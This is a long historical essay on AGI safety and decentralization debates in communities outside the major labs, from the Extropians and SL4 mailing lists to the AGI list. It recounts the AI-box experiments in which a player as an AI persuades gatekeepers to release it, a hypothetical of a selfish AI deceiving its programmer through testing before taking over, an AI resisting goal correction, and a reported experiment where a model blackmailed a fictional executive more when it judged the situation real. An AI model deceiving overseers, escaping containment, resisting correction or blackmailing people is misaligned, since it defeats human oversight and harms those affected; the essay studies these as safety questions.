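# Safety and decentralization in AGI communities outside the major labs, from the 1990s mailing lists to 2026

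## The communities, the dangers they discuss and the meanings of decentralization

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle a wide range of tasks and settings, as people can. A few large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now do most of the expensive work towards it. But people outside such companies have been trying to build AGI, or arguing about how anyone should build it, since the 1990s. The earliest met on mailing lists such as Extropians and SL4. Others are independent researchers who work on their own designs and gather at a small yearly conference. Volunteers in open-source collectives such as OpenCog and EleutherAI publish their programs or trained models for anyone to use. More recently, projects such as SingularityNET have raised money by selling digital tokens and aim to run AI on computers that no single company owns.

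These groups never formed one movement. Some of their members came to think that AGI would probably end human life, while others wanted it as soon as possible. Over the decades, people in these groups have repeatedly argued that spreading AI among many people makes it safer. Whether that is right depends on the danger in question and on what is being spread.

### Where the name came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, about future technologies and their risks. Few people noticed it. Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* describes how the name spread by another route. Around 2002, Goertzel, an AI researcher who has since led several projects outside the large companies, was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed likely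 to annoy people, so Goertzel emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same thing. The editors disliked that phrase because it implied that existing systems were weak, which seemed wrong for a chess program as good as Deep Blue. Philosophers had also been using it for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it had a mind really has one.

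A new name was useful because "AI" no longer meant the thinking machines that the field's founders had wanted. According to Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that Pei Wang of Temple University still updates, the ambitious early projects all failed, and most researchers turned to special-purpose programs in the 1970s and 1980s. General intelligence became nearly taboo. Those who still wanted to work on it held a workshop of about 40 people in 2006, then started their own conferences in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Wang writes that many of them considered AGI to be the same thing as AI in its original sense.

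Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that an AGI would have the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given the right experience. They did not mean that it would know everything. Other definitions are stricter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, uses the term only for AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The difference matters for arguments about danger because a system only about as capable as one person could do a good deal of harm, but would not obviously be able to overpower everyone else.

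### Three dangers

Misalignment is an AI pursuing aims that its makers did not intend. Suppose engineers tell a very capable AI to keep a company's computers running, and it comes to treat their attempts to switch it off as another outage. Nobody benefits from this error. The usual argument that such an error could end in catastrophe is that power and resources help with almost any aim, so a capable enough AI with the wrong aims has a reason to gather both and to stop people from interfering. The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend this argument as credible in *Misalignment or misuse?*, but they grant that establishing it would take far more empirical evidence than anyone has.

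Misuse is people doing harm with an AI that works as designed, such as a gang breaking into hospital computers or someone making a pathogen. Concentration of power is a company, state or small group using control of AI to dominate everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung include this third danger in the second, since their "misuse catastrophe" covers rulers who set up a dictatorship with the help of an obedient AGI. This report separates the two because their remedies conflict. Restricting the AI to fewer people helps against the gang, but spreading it to more people helps against a would-be dictator.

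Work to prevent misalignment can make the other two dangers worse. The would-be dictator needs an AI that reliably does what its operators want, and could not use one that ignores them, though such an AI may be dangerous in other ways. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this tradeoff varies with the alignment method, since some methods need not help people misuse an AI but many current ones plausibly do.

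Measures against misuse, in turn, can concentrate power. The obvious measure is for a company to keep its most capable models behind its own service, where staff can watch for abuse and cut off abusers. But the company can also use this control for other purposes. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) gives the example of a policy under which Anthropic could silently worsen its AI's answers to users who seemed to be training rival systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its own to make.

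The same tension appears on a larger scale in proposals to merge Western AGI work into one project, which Forethought analyzes in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* A single project might be easier to protect from spies, but there would be no other Western project to balance it. Forethought tentatively opposes the merger for that reason, though it calls the overall question very unclear. Secrecy would not necessarily solve misalignment either. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes two threats from advanced systems that companies use only internally. People could lose control of the systems, or a few insiders could gather power without anyone outside detecting it.

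Measures against concentration can help people who want to misuse AI. If a developer publishes a model so that no company has a monopoly on it, criminals can also download it and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that the developer can no longer see what people do with the model. They expect the danger from the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining such models takes a lot of computing power and skill.

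The effect of publishing a model on misalignment is less clear. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that it makes loss of control worse than a closed release does. The Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework, publishes models itself and so has an interest in that finding. The framework does, however, include a related kind of accident, in which people who retrain a published model for harmless purposes unintentionally weaken its safety training.

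### What people mean by spreading AI

Software is open source when its developers publish the code so that anyone may read, change and run it. A modern AI model also depends on its weights, a vast collection of numbers that developers adjust during training, and the code is of little use without them. A model is open-weight when its developer publishes the weights so that anyone may run and retrain it, with or without the code and data behind it. People often loosely call such models open source. Meta's Llama models, for example, are only open-weight, because Meta withholds the training code and restricts use through its licence.

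A fork is a copy of a project or model that someone else develops separately. Someone who forks an open-weight model can change it a great deal, but cannot repeat the original training without the missing training code and data.

Decentralization means spreading AI among many parties, and the word has at least three senses. It can concern who can copy the system, whose computers run it, or who decides what it does. Linux, the open-weight models described above, and blockchains differ in which of these senses apply to them. Linux is an open-source operating system that runs on a large share of the world's servers. A blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, is a record that many computers keep jointly without a central owner.

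| | Linux | An open-weight model | A blockchain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can copy it? | Anyone | Anyone can copy the weights, but perhaps not the training code and data | Usually anyone can copy the code, but a copy starts without the original's users |
| Whose computers run it? | Each user's own, or a hosting company's | Each user's own, or a hosting company's if the model is large | Those of many participants, who keep one shared record |
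| Who decides what it does? | Linus Torvalds and other maintainers for the main version; anyone for a fork | The developer until release; after that, each holder for their own copy | No single party; changes need broad agreement among developers, operators and users |

Most confusion arises in the bottom row. A small group decides what goes into the main version of Linux, but users who dislike its decisions can leave and take the code with them, which gives the group a reason to listen. The public has no say in how an open-weight model is trained. Once it is released, each holder can override the developer's choices on their own machine, and nobody can enforce a common rule on all the copies. A blockchain does have a common rule, and the difficulty is getting people to agree on it.

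Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a related distinction in a 2017 essay that the Foundation for Economic Education carries under the title *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*. He counts a system's computers separately from the people who control them. A content delivery network, for example, keeps copies of web pages on machines in many places, but one company controls them all. Buterin also asks whether a system cut in half would keep working as two systems, as the English language would. A blockchain is harder to split because its purpose is to maintain one record that everybody accepts.

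For AI, decentralization is hardest to achieve in the sense that concerns computers. Computers shrank and spread into homes after the 1960s, but *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that AI systems have been growing and moving into ever larger data centers. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. Even someone who has downloaded a leading open model and has full permission to use it may still need to rent a company's machines to run it.

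### Many AIs in many hands

The claim is that many AIs controlled by many people would check one another, whereas nothing would check a single AI controlled by a few. Sam Altman gave a well-known version in 2015 as a founder of OpenAI. In remarks reported by the magazine Elektor, Altman reasoned that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that in the same way "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". Altman thought this more likely than a world with a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else.

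Altman had something like policing in mind. Konwinski's argument relies more on correcting mistakes, as in medicine and aviation, which became safer because many people could challenge accepted practice and find errors in it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* focuses on the risks of a single controller. Ruthless people would compete to run it, and a single accident or theft there could be catastrophic. It would also probably test its systems less thoroughly than many rivals would, making it easier for a deceptive AI to fool. *AI centralization and the One Ring* mostly warns about centralized power, but it concedes that separate developers may find it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

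Distributing AI among many people does not necessarily produce many different AIs, though. In an example from Buterin's essay, four jet engines are safer than one unless all four came from the same factory and a rogue employee put the same fault in each. Similarly, if a million people run copies of one open-weight model, every copy has the same faults. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few published models underlie a large share of applications, one flaw can cause failures in many places at once, and nobody can make the people downstream install a fix. The owners may also be less independent than they look. Buterin doubted that Bitcoin's operators were acting independently when those controlling 90% of its computing power could turn up at the same conference.

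The check also depends on the AIs being of roughly similar strength. How long they remain so depends on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A hard takeoff takes days or months, and a soft one takes years or decades. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests. Suppose the gap is eight months. In a soft takeoff lasting ten years, the followers stay fairly close to the leader throughout. In a hard takeoff lasting two months, the leader finishes before the followers start, so the number of followers makes little difference.

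Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to build AGI could determine what happened next for the whole world, if progress were fast enough and sufficiently concentrated in one place. The project might give power back to others, for instance by publishing its models, but only if it chose to. A hard takeoff therefore undermines the case for relying on many AIs, but it does not make a single project safe, because nobody could stop the people running it if they had misjudged their AI or had bad intentions.

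The other condition is the offence–defence balance, meaning whether a given advance in AI helps attackers or defenders more. Suppose ten million people have a very capable AI, and ten of them, or one in a million, want to cause mass death. If defenders can spot and block each attempt, the well-meaning majority provides real protection, and giving them better AI improves it. But if a single success is enough and nobody can undo it, the majority offers little protection, and each additional person with the AI adds to the risk.

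Which of these is closer to the truth varies by field. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel contrasts a hacked computer, which someone can repair, with a released virus, which nobody can call back. The answer also depends on how fast the harm strikes, whether defenders can see it coming and whether they can trace it to a culprit. An attacker may need only a brief lead in one area, while defenders have to be good enough in all of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The advantage is less clear in computer security, because defenders can use the same tools as attackers to find flaws and patch them early.

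Goertzel is one of the most persistent advocates of decentralized AGI, but he does not think decentralization is safe in itself. He concedes that no way of organizing AI makes it easy to prevent a catastrophe from engineered pathogens. He doubts that keeping AGI secret inside a company would give robust protection either, because rivals can steal the technology or work out how to reproduce it.

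## From enthusiasm to alarm on the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists, 1991 to 2002

The people who first argued about these dangers online mostly wanted superhuman AI to arrive soon. From 1991 many of them met on the Extropians mailing list, which formed around the Extropy Institute, led by the philosopher Max More. Its members wanted to use technology to overcome ageing, limited intelligence and other human constraints. The economist Robin Hanson, the futurist Anders Sandberg and the encryption programmer Hal Finney posted to the list.

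The list's politics were mostly libertarian. One of the Extropians' published principles was "spontaneous order", the free-market idea that good arrangements can arise from many people's choices with nobody in charge. Members who believed this were unlikely to want an authority to decide who could build AI.

### The case for hurrying

Much of the list's thinking about AI came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist. His 1993 essay *Technological Singularity* describes the "Singularity" as the point at which "our old models must be discarded" because people have created an intelligence greater than their own. That intelligence could design a better one, which could do the same, so change might soon become too fast for people to follow.

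Dan Clemmensen argued for hurrying toward superhuman intelligence in *Paths to the Singularity*, an April 1996 essay that Broderick (2002) reposted. Clemmensen expected people and computers working together on the internet to produce the first superhuman intelligence, which would take over every computer online within hours. Delay was "likely to be futile" if the result would be bad for humanity, and if it would be good, people would die waiting for it. Clemmensen rejected taking time to design a good superintelligence, because either another group would build one first or the finished mind would turn out good or bad regardless of its designers' efforts.

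Even on its own terms, the argument overlooks the years that a delay would give people who would otherwise die in a bad Singularity. More importantly, it assumes that a growing mind sheds whatever its makers put into it. Clemmensen allowed that racist or fascist collaborators might distort the early system, but only until it "outgrows" their ideas. If the makers' choices last, there is a good reason to slow down and choose well.

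Eliezer Yudkowsky later became the best-known advocate of doing so, but he began on Clemmensen's side. On 18 November 1996, aged 17, he announced to the list an essay that offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The accelerationists of the 2020s would say much the same. In a September 1998 post, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled finding the idea in a library copy of Vinge's fiction and thinking, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

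By 1999 Yudkowsky had a more urgent reason for haste. In *The Plan to Singularity*, written in 1999 and 2000, he named nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. By this he meant machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. In a message that den Otter (1999) quoted on 25 March, Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of survival at 30% or less. He expected a nanotechnological war before 2015 and a self-improving AI in about 2020. He therefore saw superhuman intelligence as a possible rescue, and did not think people could be "picky" about what kind they got.

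Den Otter, another subscriber, thought superhuman minds were more dangerous than nanotechnology, the reverse of Yudkowsky's view. He saw nanotechnology as a fairly dumb tool in the hands of fairly dumb people, whereas a superhuman mind could do as it liked with everyone. He called the comparison "God vs monkeys with fancy toys." He expected all libertarians to refuse to live "at the mercy of posthuman Gods", even ones that had once been human, and thought a rational person would delay the Singularity until they could become superhuman themselves.

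In July den Otter suggested that a group develop uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, and then upload everyone in the project at the same moment so that nobody would get a head start. This was an early proposal to make superhuman intelligence safe by sharing it, although it protected only the project's members and left everyone else at their mercy.

Yudkowsky replied on 23 July 1999 that a "Synchronized Singularity simply isn't feasible". At current rates, he estimated, nanotechnology would arrive in 2015, superhuman AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040, with another 20 years before ordinary people could afford it. Someone would have to prevent wars, stop AI programmers and restrain would-be dictators for decades. The forecast of a nanotechnological war by 2015 was wrong, which removed much of the reason for rushing, but making everybody wait for the slowest would have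 been difficult regardless of those dates.

David Brin, another novelist, offered a different argument for sharing power in the *comments on Vinge's Singularity* that Hanson collected in 1998. Brin wrote that science, justice, democracy and free markets all rely on the "mutual accountability that comes from open flows of information". This is close to the later idea that many AIs would check one another. But accountability takes time, and on 30 August 1999 Yudkowsky described his hope that some open-source AI code, a worldwide network and a poorly secured nanotechnology laboratory would produce a Singularity "before anyone has time to panic".

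### Those who welcomed replacement by machines

Some writers whom Extropians admired went further and accepted that machines would replace people. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines threatened human existence. He thought people should build them anyway, because a culture that declined would eventually succumb to its competitors or to some natural disaster. Moravec thought of the machines as humanity's children, who would inherit its culture without its biology.

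Hugo de Garis, who was building artificial neural networks in Japan in the 1990s, expected people to fight over whether to build godlike machines, which he called "artilects". One side, the Cosmists, would see building them as humanity's highest purpose, even at the risk of the machines exterminating people. The other side, the Terrans, would consider that risk unacceptable and be willing to kill Cosmists to prevent it. De Garis predicted a war with billions of deaths. He leaned towards the Cosmists, but also said he wanted to warn the public.

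The prospect of AI replacing humans fit poorly with the Extropians' main ambition, which was to become superhuman themselves. In July 1999, one subscriber complained of feeling alienated because most people on the list worshipped AI researchers such as Moravec and Marvin Minsky, who did "*not* have our best interest in mind". Yudkowsky replied on 23 July and asked to be included with those researchers, saying he had "openly declared" that his "first allegiance is not to humanity".

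### SL4

In early 2000 Yudkowsky started a second list, SL4, for people who already took the Singularity seriously. The name, short for "Shock Level 4", came from his scale of how much future technology a person could consider calmly, which ran from everyday devices at level 0 to the Singularity at level 4. In October 2000 he said that someone at level 2 could think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". He put New Age believers, who he said were still impressed by pyramids, at about minus 3. The Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, told readers that their own level was probably the one at which lower levels seemed boring and higher ones flaky.

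Yudkowsky wanted less open-ended argument on SL4 than on the Extropians' list. On 8 February 2002 he described SL4 as a "topic focus" list "rather than a 'free speech' list". Moderators kept it to advanced questions so that members did not have to go over the basics again. SL4's chat room was more relaxed, and its web page carried a warning to newcomers that whoever answered them might think "the Singularity is a kind of fish". The room ran on the same machine as the Extropy Institute's chat, and many people used both.

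Misuse came up almost at once. On 12 March 2000 a member forwarded a *Washington Post* article about Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let individuals make self-copying things that nobody could recall. Unlike nuclear weapons, these might not be hard to build, so he thought the danger would come from "rogue individuals" more than rogue states. Greg A, the head of a small software company, replied on 2 April and proposed more automation as the remedy, including the kind his company was developing.

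### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky gave his own explanation on 6 November 2000, writing that he had been "somewhat cavalier" about making AI friendly, mostly because he "took objective morality as the default assumption". If there are moral facts, and any sufficiently intelligent mind will discover them and act on them, then nobody needs to design an AI's goals, and an AI that replaces humanity will have a good reason for doing so. Without that assumption, an AI's behaviour depends on the goals it starts with, and most possible goals do not include looking after people.

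Finney had made a similar point two months earlier. In a message that Yudkowsky answered on 5 September 2000, Finney called it contradictory to imagine a system that "chooses its own goals", because choosing requires some way of ranking the options, and the builders have to supply the first one. Finney also expected to have time to get it right. AI would start as a smart coding aid, then become as capable as a dull human, then an ordinary one, then a genius, and people would have to direct it through the early stages. Yudkowsky agreed that people would have to direct it, but added, "Assuming that none of the phases named skip by too fast."

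In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, originally to carry out his plans to build a self-improving AI. Much of his work there soon focused on how to give such an AI the right goals, which he called the problem of Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky first exchanged messages with Goertzel on SL4 at about this time. Goertzel was then building an AI called Webmind at a New York company of the same name, and had read an early draft of Yudkowsky's design. On 24 October 2000 Yudkowsky described their disagreement to the Extropians. He wrote that Goertzel seemed to expect an AI that would become more intelligent slowly and operate "within the context of a human economy". Yudkowsky thought a very rapid rise was more likely, and hoped Goertzel would at least agree "that it makes sense to overdesign for that scenario".

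An AI that rises slowly within an economy has to buy its computers and sell its services, so people can correct it or stop dealing with it. A sudden rise leaves no time for that, and the outcome depends on the first AI's goals. Yudkowsky meant overdesign to cover both cases, since unnecessary precautions would waste only some effort. But this assumes that people can design useful precautions for a kind of AI that does not exist yet. Damien Broderick, the Australian writer who later reposted Clemmensen's essay, thought most AI researchers would find this premature, like makers of horse-drawn carriages worrying about the sound barrier. Yudkowsky answered on 25 October that he would worry when someone built "a self-improving horse and buggy". In May 2003 Goertzel still considered the speed of takeoff the main division in the list's arguments over Friendly AI.

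### *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his answer in April 2001, and the Singularity Institute published it on 15 June. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as producing actions that benefit people and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. The design had to keep working however intelligent the AI became, so it could not depend on keeping the AI ignorant or feeding it false information. Yudkowsky considered it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

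He began by rejecting the film image of a robot that resents its makers. He argued that people are selfish and rebel against masters because evolution shaped them that way, and that an AI would have no such motives unless its builders supplied them. The AI would have one overriding goal, Friendliness, and would pursue everything else, including its own survival, only as a means to it. This addresses resentment but not errors in the overriding goal itself.

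The most original part of the design, which Yudkowsky called "external reference semantics", dealt with such errors. Suppose that programmers tell an AI to make people smile, then realize that it could do so by drugging them. If the AI's goal is simply to produce smiles, it has a reason to resist correction, because a corrected AI would produce fewer of them. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI treat its stated goals as a best guess at what its programmers were trying to describe. It should then accept the correction as better evidence of what they meant than the original instruction.

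Corrections catch only the mistakes that programmers notice, so the AI was also to learn the reasons behind their judgements and use them to find mistakes itself. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which is and direct cars there, whichever party its programmers belonged to. A third element extended this to the AI's own construction. If the AI discovered that one of its goals came from a typing error, it would have grounds for dropping that goal. Fixed prohibitions and a hardware "flight recorder" for reconstructing how the AI's mind had developed were to provide some protection if the rest failed.

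Goertzel called the document "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". But nobody had built the system it described, and some of its hardest problems remained open. For example, an AI might understand perfectly what its programmers meant and still not care, unless someone found a way to make it care. Yudkowsky conceded that twenty futurists would give twenty different answers about what counts as Friendly. He wanted an AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was, but people outside the project would have had no obvious way to tell such an AI from one that merely obeyed its makers.

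That matters because the document contemplates putting a single AI in charge of almost everything. In its "Sysop Scenario", a superintelligence runs all the matter in the solar system like an operating system, and people can do as they wish except to one another without consent. The aim is still libertarian, as Yudkowsky's usual short description of Friendliness included an end to involuntary "pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". But people's protection depends on one incorruptible AI with no rivals to check it. Despite his new alarm, the policy chapter opposes both government regulation and giving up the technology. It favours selective support, which means helping safer technologies so that they arrive first.

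Some people on the lists wanted to build AI in the open, mainly for practical reasons. In a message that Arctic Fox (2001) quoted on 19 April, Adrian Tymes told Yudkowsky that publishing everything, in enough detail for a stranger to build the system, was "a practical prerequisite" to building it at all. Members of SL4 had been discussing a self-improving open-source AI, and Yudkowsky's own *Plan to Singularity* had also relied on open source until he added a note dropping that part. Tymes's argument was about getting a complicated program to work, not about whether publication would make the result safer. On Yudkowsky's view of takeoff, publication might let someone less careful finish first.

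### The AI-box experiments

Many people on the lists thought that Friendliness was unnecessary because builders could keep an AI on a sealed computer and communicate with it only by text until they were sure it was safe. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would persuade someone to release it. When others said that nothing could persuade them, he offered to play the AI himself.

The two players met in a private chat channel for at least two hours. One played the AI and the other played a gatekeeper, who alone could release it and could refuse for any reason or none. Yudkowsky announced the first two games to the Extropians on 6 July 2002. Nathan Russell, the gatekeeper in March, would have collected $10 for keeping the AI in, and David McFadzean, the gatekeeper in July, would have collected $20. Both let the AI out. Yudkowsky said on 8 July that McFadzean had held out for about four hours.

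Yudkowsky wrote down his rules afterwards but said he had followed them from the start. They barred the person playing the AI from offering real money or making real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release phrase did not count as being let out. Within the story, however, the AI could claim almost anything. If the gatekeeper asked for a cure for cancer, the AI could produce one, and both players had to accept that it worked.

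Neither player could reveal what they had said. Yudkowsky explained on 9 July 2002 that readers of the transcript would decide they "wouldn't have been convinced by that". The secrecy also prevented anyone from judging whether his arguments would work on a real guard. Finney found the results fascinating, but wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been and what they imagined would happen if they gave in. He suggested that other people question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, which Yudkowsky thought was a good idea.

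Yudkowsky later played three more games for stakes of thousands of dollars, winning the first and losing the other two. The gatekeeper who released him had decided not to care about the money, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone who had a strong reason to win outside the game itself. Justin Corwin, another member of SL4, ran his own experiments and published part of a transcript.

Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and five games cannot show how often real guards would give in. Russell and McFadzean had each been sure that they would refuse, and both were wrong, so that kind of confidence is a poor basis for a safety plan. Players know that releasing the AI in a game will kill nobody, which makes yielding easier, but a large bet gives them a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with the AI's arguments. Yudkowsky's two losses are not very reassuring, because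 a superhuman AI might be far more persuasive than he was. The games also tested only one gatekeeper at a time, and he listed a committee of them as a variant for someone else to try.

### What the lists left behind

The Singularity Institute kept working on Friendly AI, and Goertzel kept trying to build general AI. Bostrom brought many of the lists' concerns into academic philosophy. Much of the discussion on SL4 eventually moved to Less Wrong, a website that Yudkowsky started in 2009.

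In January 2026 More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and another veteran of the Extropians list, Natasha Vita-More, met online to debate AI again. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a review by a committed supporter of advanced AI, More stressed the danger of not building AGI, since everyone alive is dying of aging and AGI might help. Others argued for many imperfect layers of defence. Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project, because developers cannot inspect how the systems they build work. He wants an international treaty, backed by force, to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

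SL4 was almost inactive by about 2011, when a member proposed formally closing it. Less Wrong was by then roughly a thousand times as active. The response to the proposal was mixed and muted, and the main request was to keep the archive online.

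## The AGI mailing list and the dispute over whether theory must come before building, 2002 to 2006

Goertzel ran his own mailing list, named AGI after the new term and active by November 2002. Some people posted to both AGI and SL4, so the same argument often appeared on both. But SL4 existed to discuss the Singularity, while most AGI regulars were trying to build AI systems. In one message from *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a set of extracts from the list, the writer tries to name every "serious AGI project" on the planet and asks readers to add any that are missing.

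Goertzel was working on Novamente, his successor to Webmind. Peter Voss, an entrepreneur, and Pei Wang had their own designs. Legg expected more from mathematical theory than Goertzel did. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002 and worried mainly about who would own them. Yudkowsky took part mostly as a critic, and complained that these people were trying to build minds without knowing how to make them safe.

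### Learning morality from a young AI

In early 2003 Yudkowsky summarized what he took to be Goertzel's plan for making an AI moral, and Goertzel accepted most of the summary. According to the summary, the hard part was making an AI at all. The programmers would raise a young AI and give it feedback on moral questions, and in doing so they would learn about AI morality, which no one could work out in advance.

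Goertzel mainly objected that this made him sound far more certain than he was. He accepted that it might be impossible to proceed safely without a systematic theory of AI morality. But he would have to understand AGI much better before he could tell, and he expected to get that understanding from experiments. He also doubted that anyone knew enough yet to write such a theory.

Richard Loosemore, another regular in these arguments, had a more general reason to doubt that theory could come first. In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, Loosemore (2006) argued that systems made of many simple parts that adapt and affect one another sometimes behave in ways nobody could have worked out from the rules for the parts. If minds are like that, people have to build them and observe how they behave.

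Yudkowsky replied that watching might not help, because some mistakes produce no visible sign until it is too late to fix them. He called this "silent" failure. In his example, a programmer believes that all morality comes down to rational self-interest and that an AI can improve only at a steady, modest rate, so the programmer builds a completely selfish AI and teaches it that cooperation pays.

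While the AI is young, it benefits from cooperating because the programmer supplies most of its information and can punish it. It therefore behaves well for selfish reasons. The programmer's theory predicted this, so the theory seems to be right.

The AI eventually becomes intelligent enough to notice that two things it was taught are wrong. A superintelligence would gain more by turning people into computing material than by trading with them, and the AI's own intelligence is not growing at a steady rate. It also understands deception, which the programmer had to explain to show why cooperation needs safeguards. So it makes up an attractive theory about humans and AIs growing rich together and presents this as its latest thinking.

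The AI can also work out that the programmer expects it to become only about as clever as Einstein. It therefore offers to design a much better antibiotic, a plausible project for an Einstein, if it is allowed to experiment with making proteins. A year later it has converted the solar system into computers. Yudkowsky thought this would take much less than a year, but he chose a year because Goertzel expected slower progress.

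Evidence favors one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. In this example, a kind AI and a selfish one both pass every test the programmer sets, so even a thousand passes would not change the odds between them. Goertzel planned to learn from experience whether a theory was necessary, but here he would have seen no sign of a problem even if the AI were selfish.

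Goertzel agreed that this could happen, but said he had seen nothing in Yudkowsky's writings from which to make "even a heuristic, intuitive probability estimate". Yudkowsky answered that nobody could prove this formally, because it depended on the mistakes people tend to make, but that every mistake about AI morality he had come across led to this type of failure. He also believed that a moral AI must contain some body of information far too long to arise by chance, and that programmers would have to copy it deliberately from human beings. He had not published the theory containing his argument for this.

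Goertzel deserved a fuller answer. The example starts from an AI that is already selfish, so it shows that tests can miss selfishness but not how often training produces it. A developer who trains an AI on human behaviour is also not drawing its values at random, so the low odds of getting those values by chance do not settle the matter. Yudkowsky's best reply was that someone without a theory cannot calculate how dangerous it is to lack one, which is a reason for caution but does not show how much caution is needed.

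### AIXI as a test case

Yudkowsky was also frustrated that builders could answer any criticism by saying that their own system would not have that flaw, so he proposed arguing about AIXI, a design with an exact mathematical definition. Marcus Hutter gives the definition in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007), a report dated January 2003, when he was at IDSIA, an AI institute in Switzerland.

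AIXI is an imaginary agent that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. It considers every computer program that could have produced its experiences so far, and gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 1/2ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. It then picks the action that leads to the most reward, on a weighted average across these programs.

Nobody can build AIXI, because it needs unlimited computing power. Hutter also defined a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. It still has to try them all, and there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, roughly a dozen typed characters. In *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, one member calls the work "more exciting theoretically than pragmatically", while another estimates that the approach could become practical for human-level AGI on ordinary chips.

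Yudkowsky said there were fair problems that people could solve and AIXItl could not. Legg guessed that he meant Gödel-style questions about statements that a mathematical system cannot prove. Yudkowsky said he did not, because AIXItl could learn from rewards to answer those as well as a person could. His example was a game against a copy of oneself, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. A person may realize that the copy will reason the same way, and so cooperate. AIXI treats the world as separate from itself and cannot represent that connection.

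The game was only a preliminary. Yudkowsky offered to show that Goertzel's teaching plan, applied to AIXI, would wipe out humanity and that Goertzel would not notice the fault beforehand. If he succeeded, he wanted Goertzel to treat it as a "practice loss" and admit that he was not ready to create an AI more intelligent than people. Goertzel could keep working on Novamente in the meantime.

Goertzel did not take up the challenge. He said he had not thought very hard about AIXI and had to leave in half an hour for a meeting about funding. He added that his team understood Novamente far better than he understood AIXI, so his missing a fault in AIXI did not show that they would miss one in Novamente. Yudkowsky replied that being too busy to study a danger does not make it smaller, and that "I was feeling really tired that day" would be a likely epitaph for the human species.

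Recent evidence supports Yudkowsky's view that tests are weak. In an experiment Anthropic published in June 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. But researchers learned this by experimenting on working systems, as Goertzel had expected, and nobody has yet produced the theory that Yudkowsky thought should come first.

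Yudkowsky won over at least one builder in these years. In a later essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls a man who had been relying on simulated evolution. Yudkowsky persuaded him that no simple measure of fitness would make the result friendly, and the man was horrified that he might have destroyed the world through carelessness. Yudkowsky had reacted similarly in late 2002, when he looked back at his own AI proposals of 1997.

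### Hibbard's case for democratic regulation

While Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued about what programmers should know, Hibbard thought that programmers would not make the important decisions. On 9 May 2003 he sent both lists *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), an attack on the Singularity Institute's guidelines, which drew on *Creating Friendly AI*. He accepted that individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas, and that many of them would want AI to benefit everyone. But he expected wealthy organizations to get hold of the ideas by reading them, buying them or hiring the people who had them. He thought governments might also seize them, as had happened with encryption research in the 1970s.

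Hibbard expected the most powerful AIs to run on "the $5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations" rather than on a researcher's $5,000 machine. Companies would give their AIs the goal of making profits, and governments would give theirs the goal of gaining political and military power. He thought the dangerous systems would be those that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people. He wanted a public movement strong enough to win elections and set up an agency to monitor AI development.

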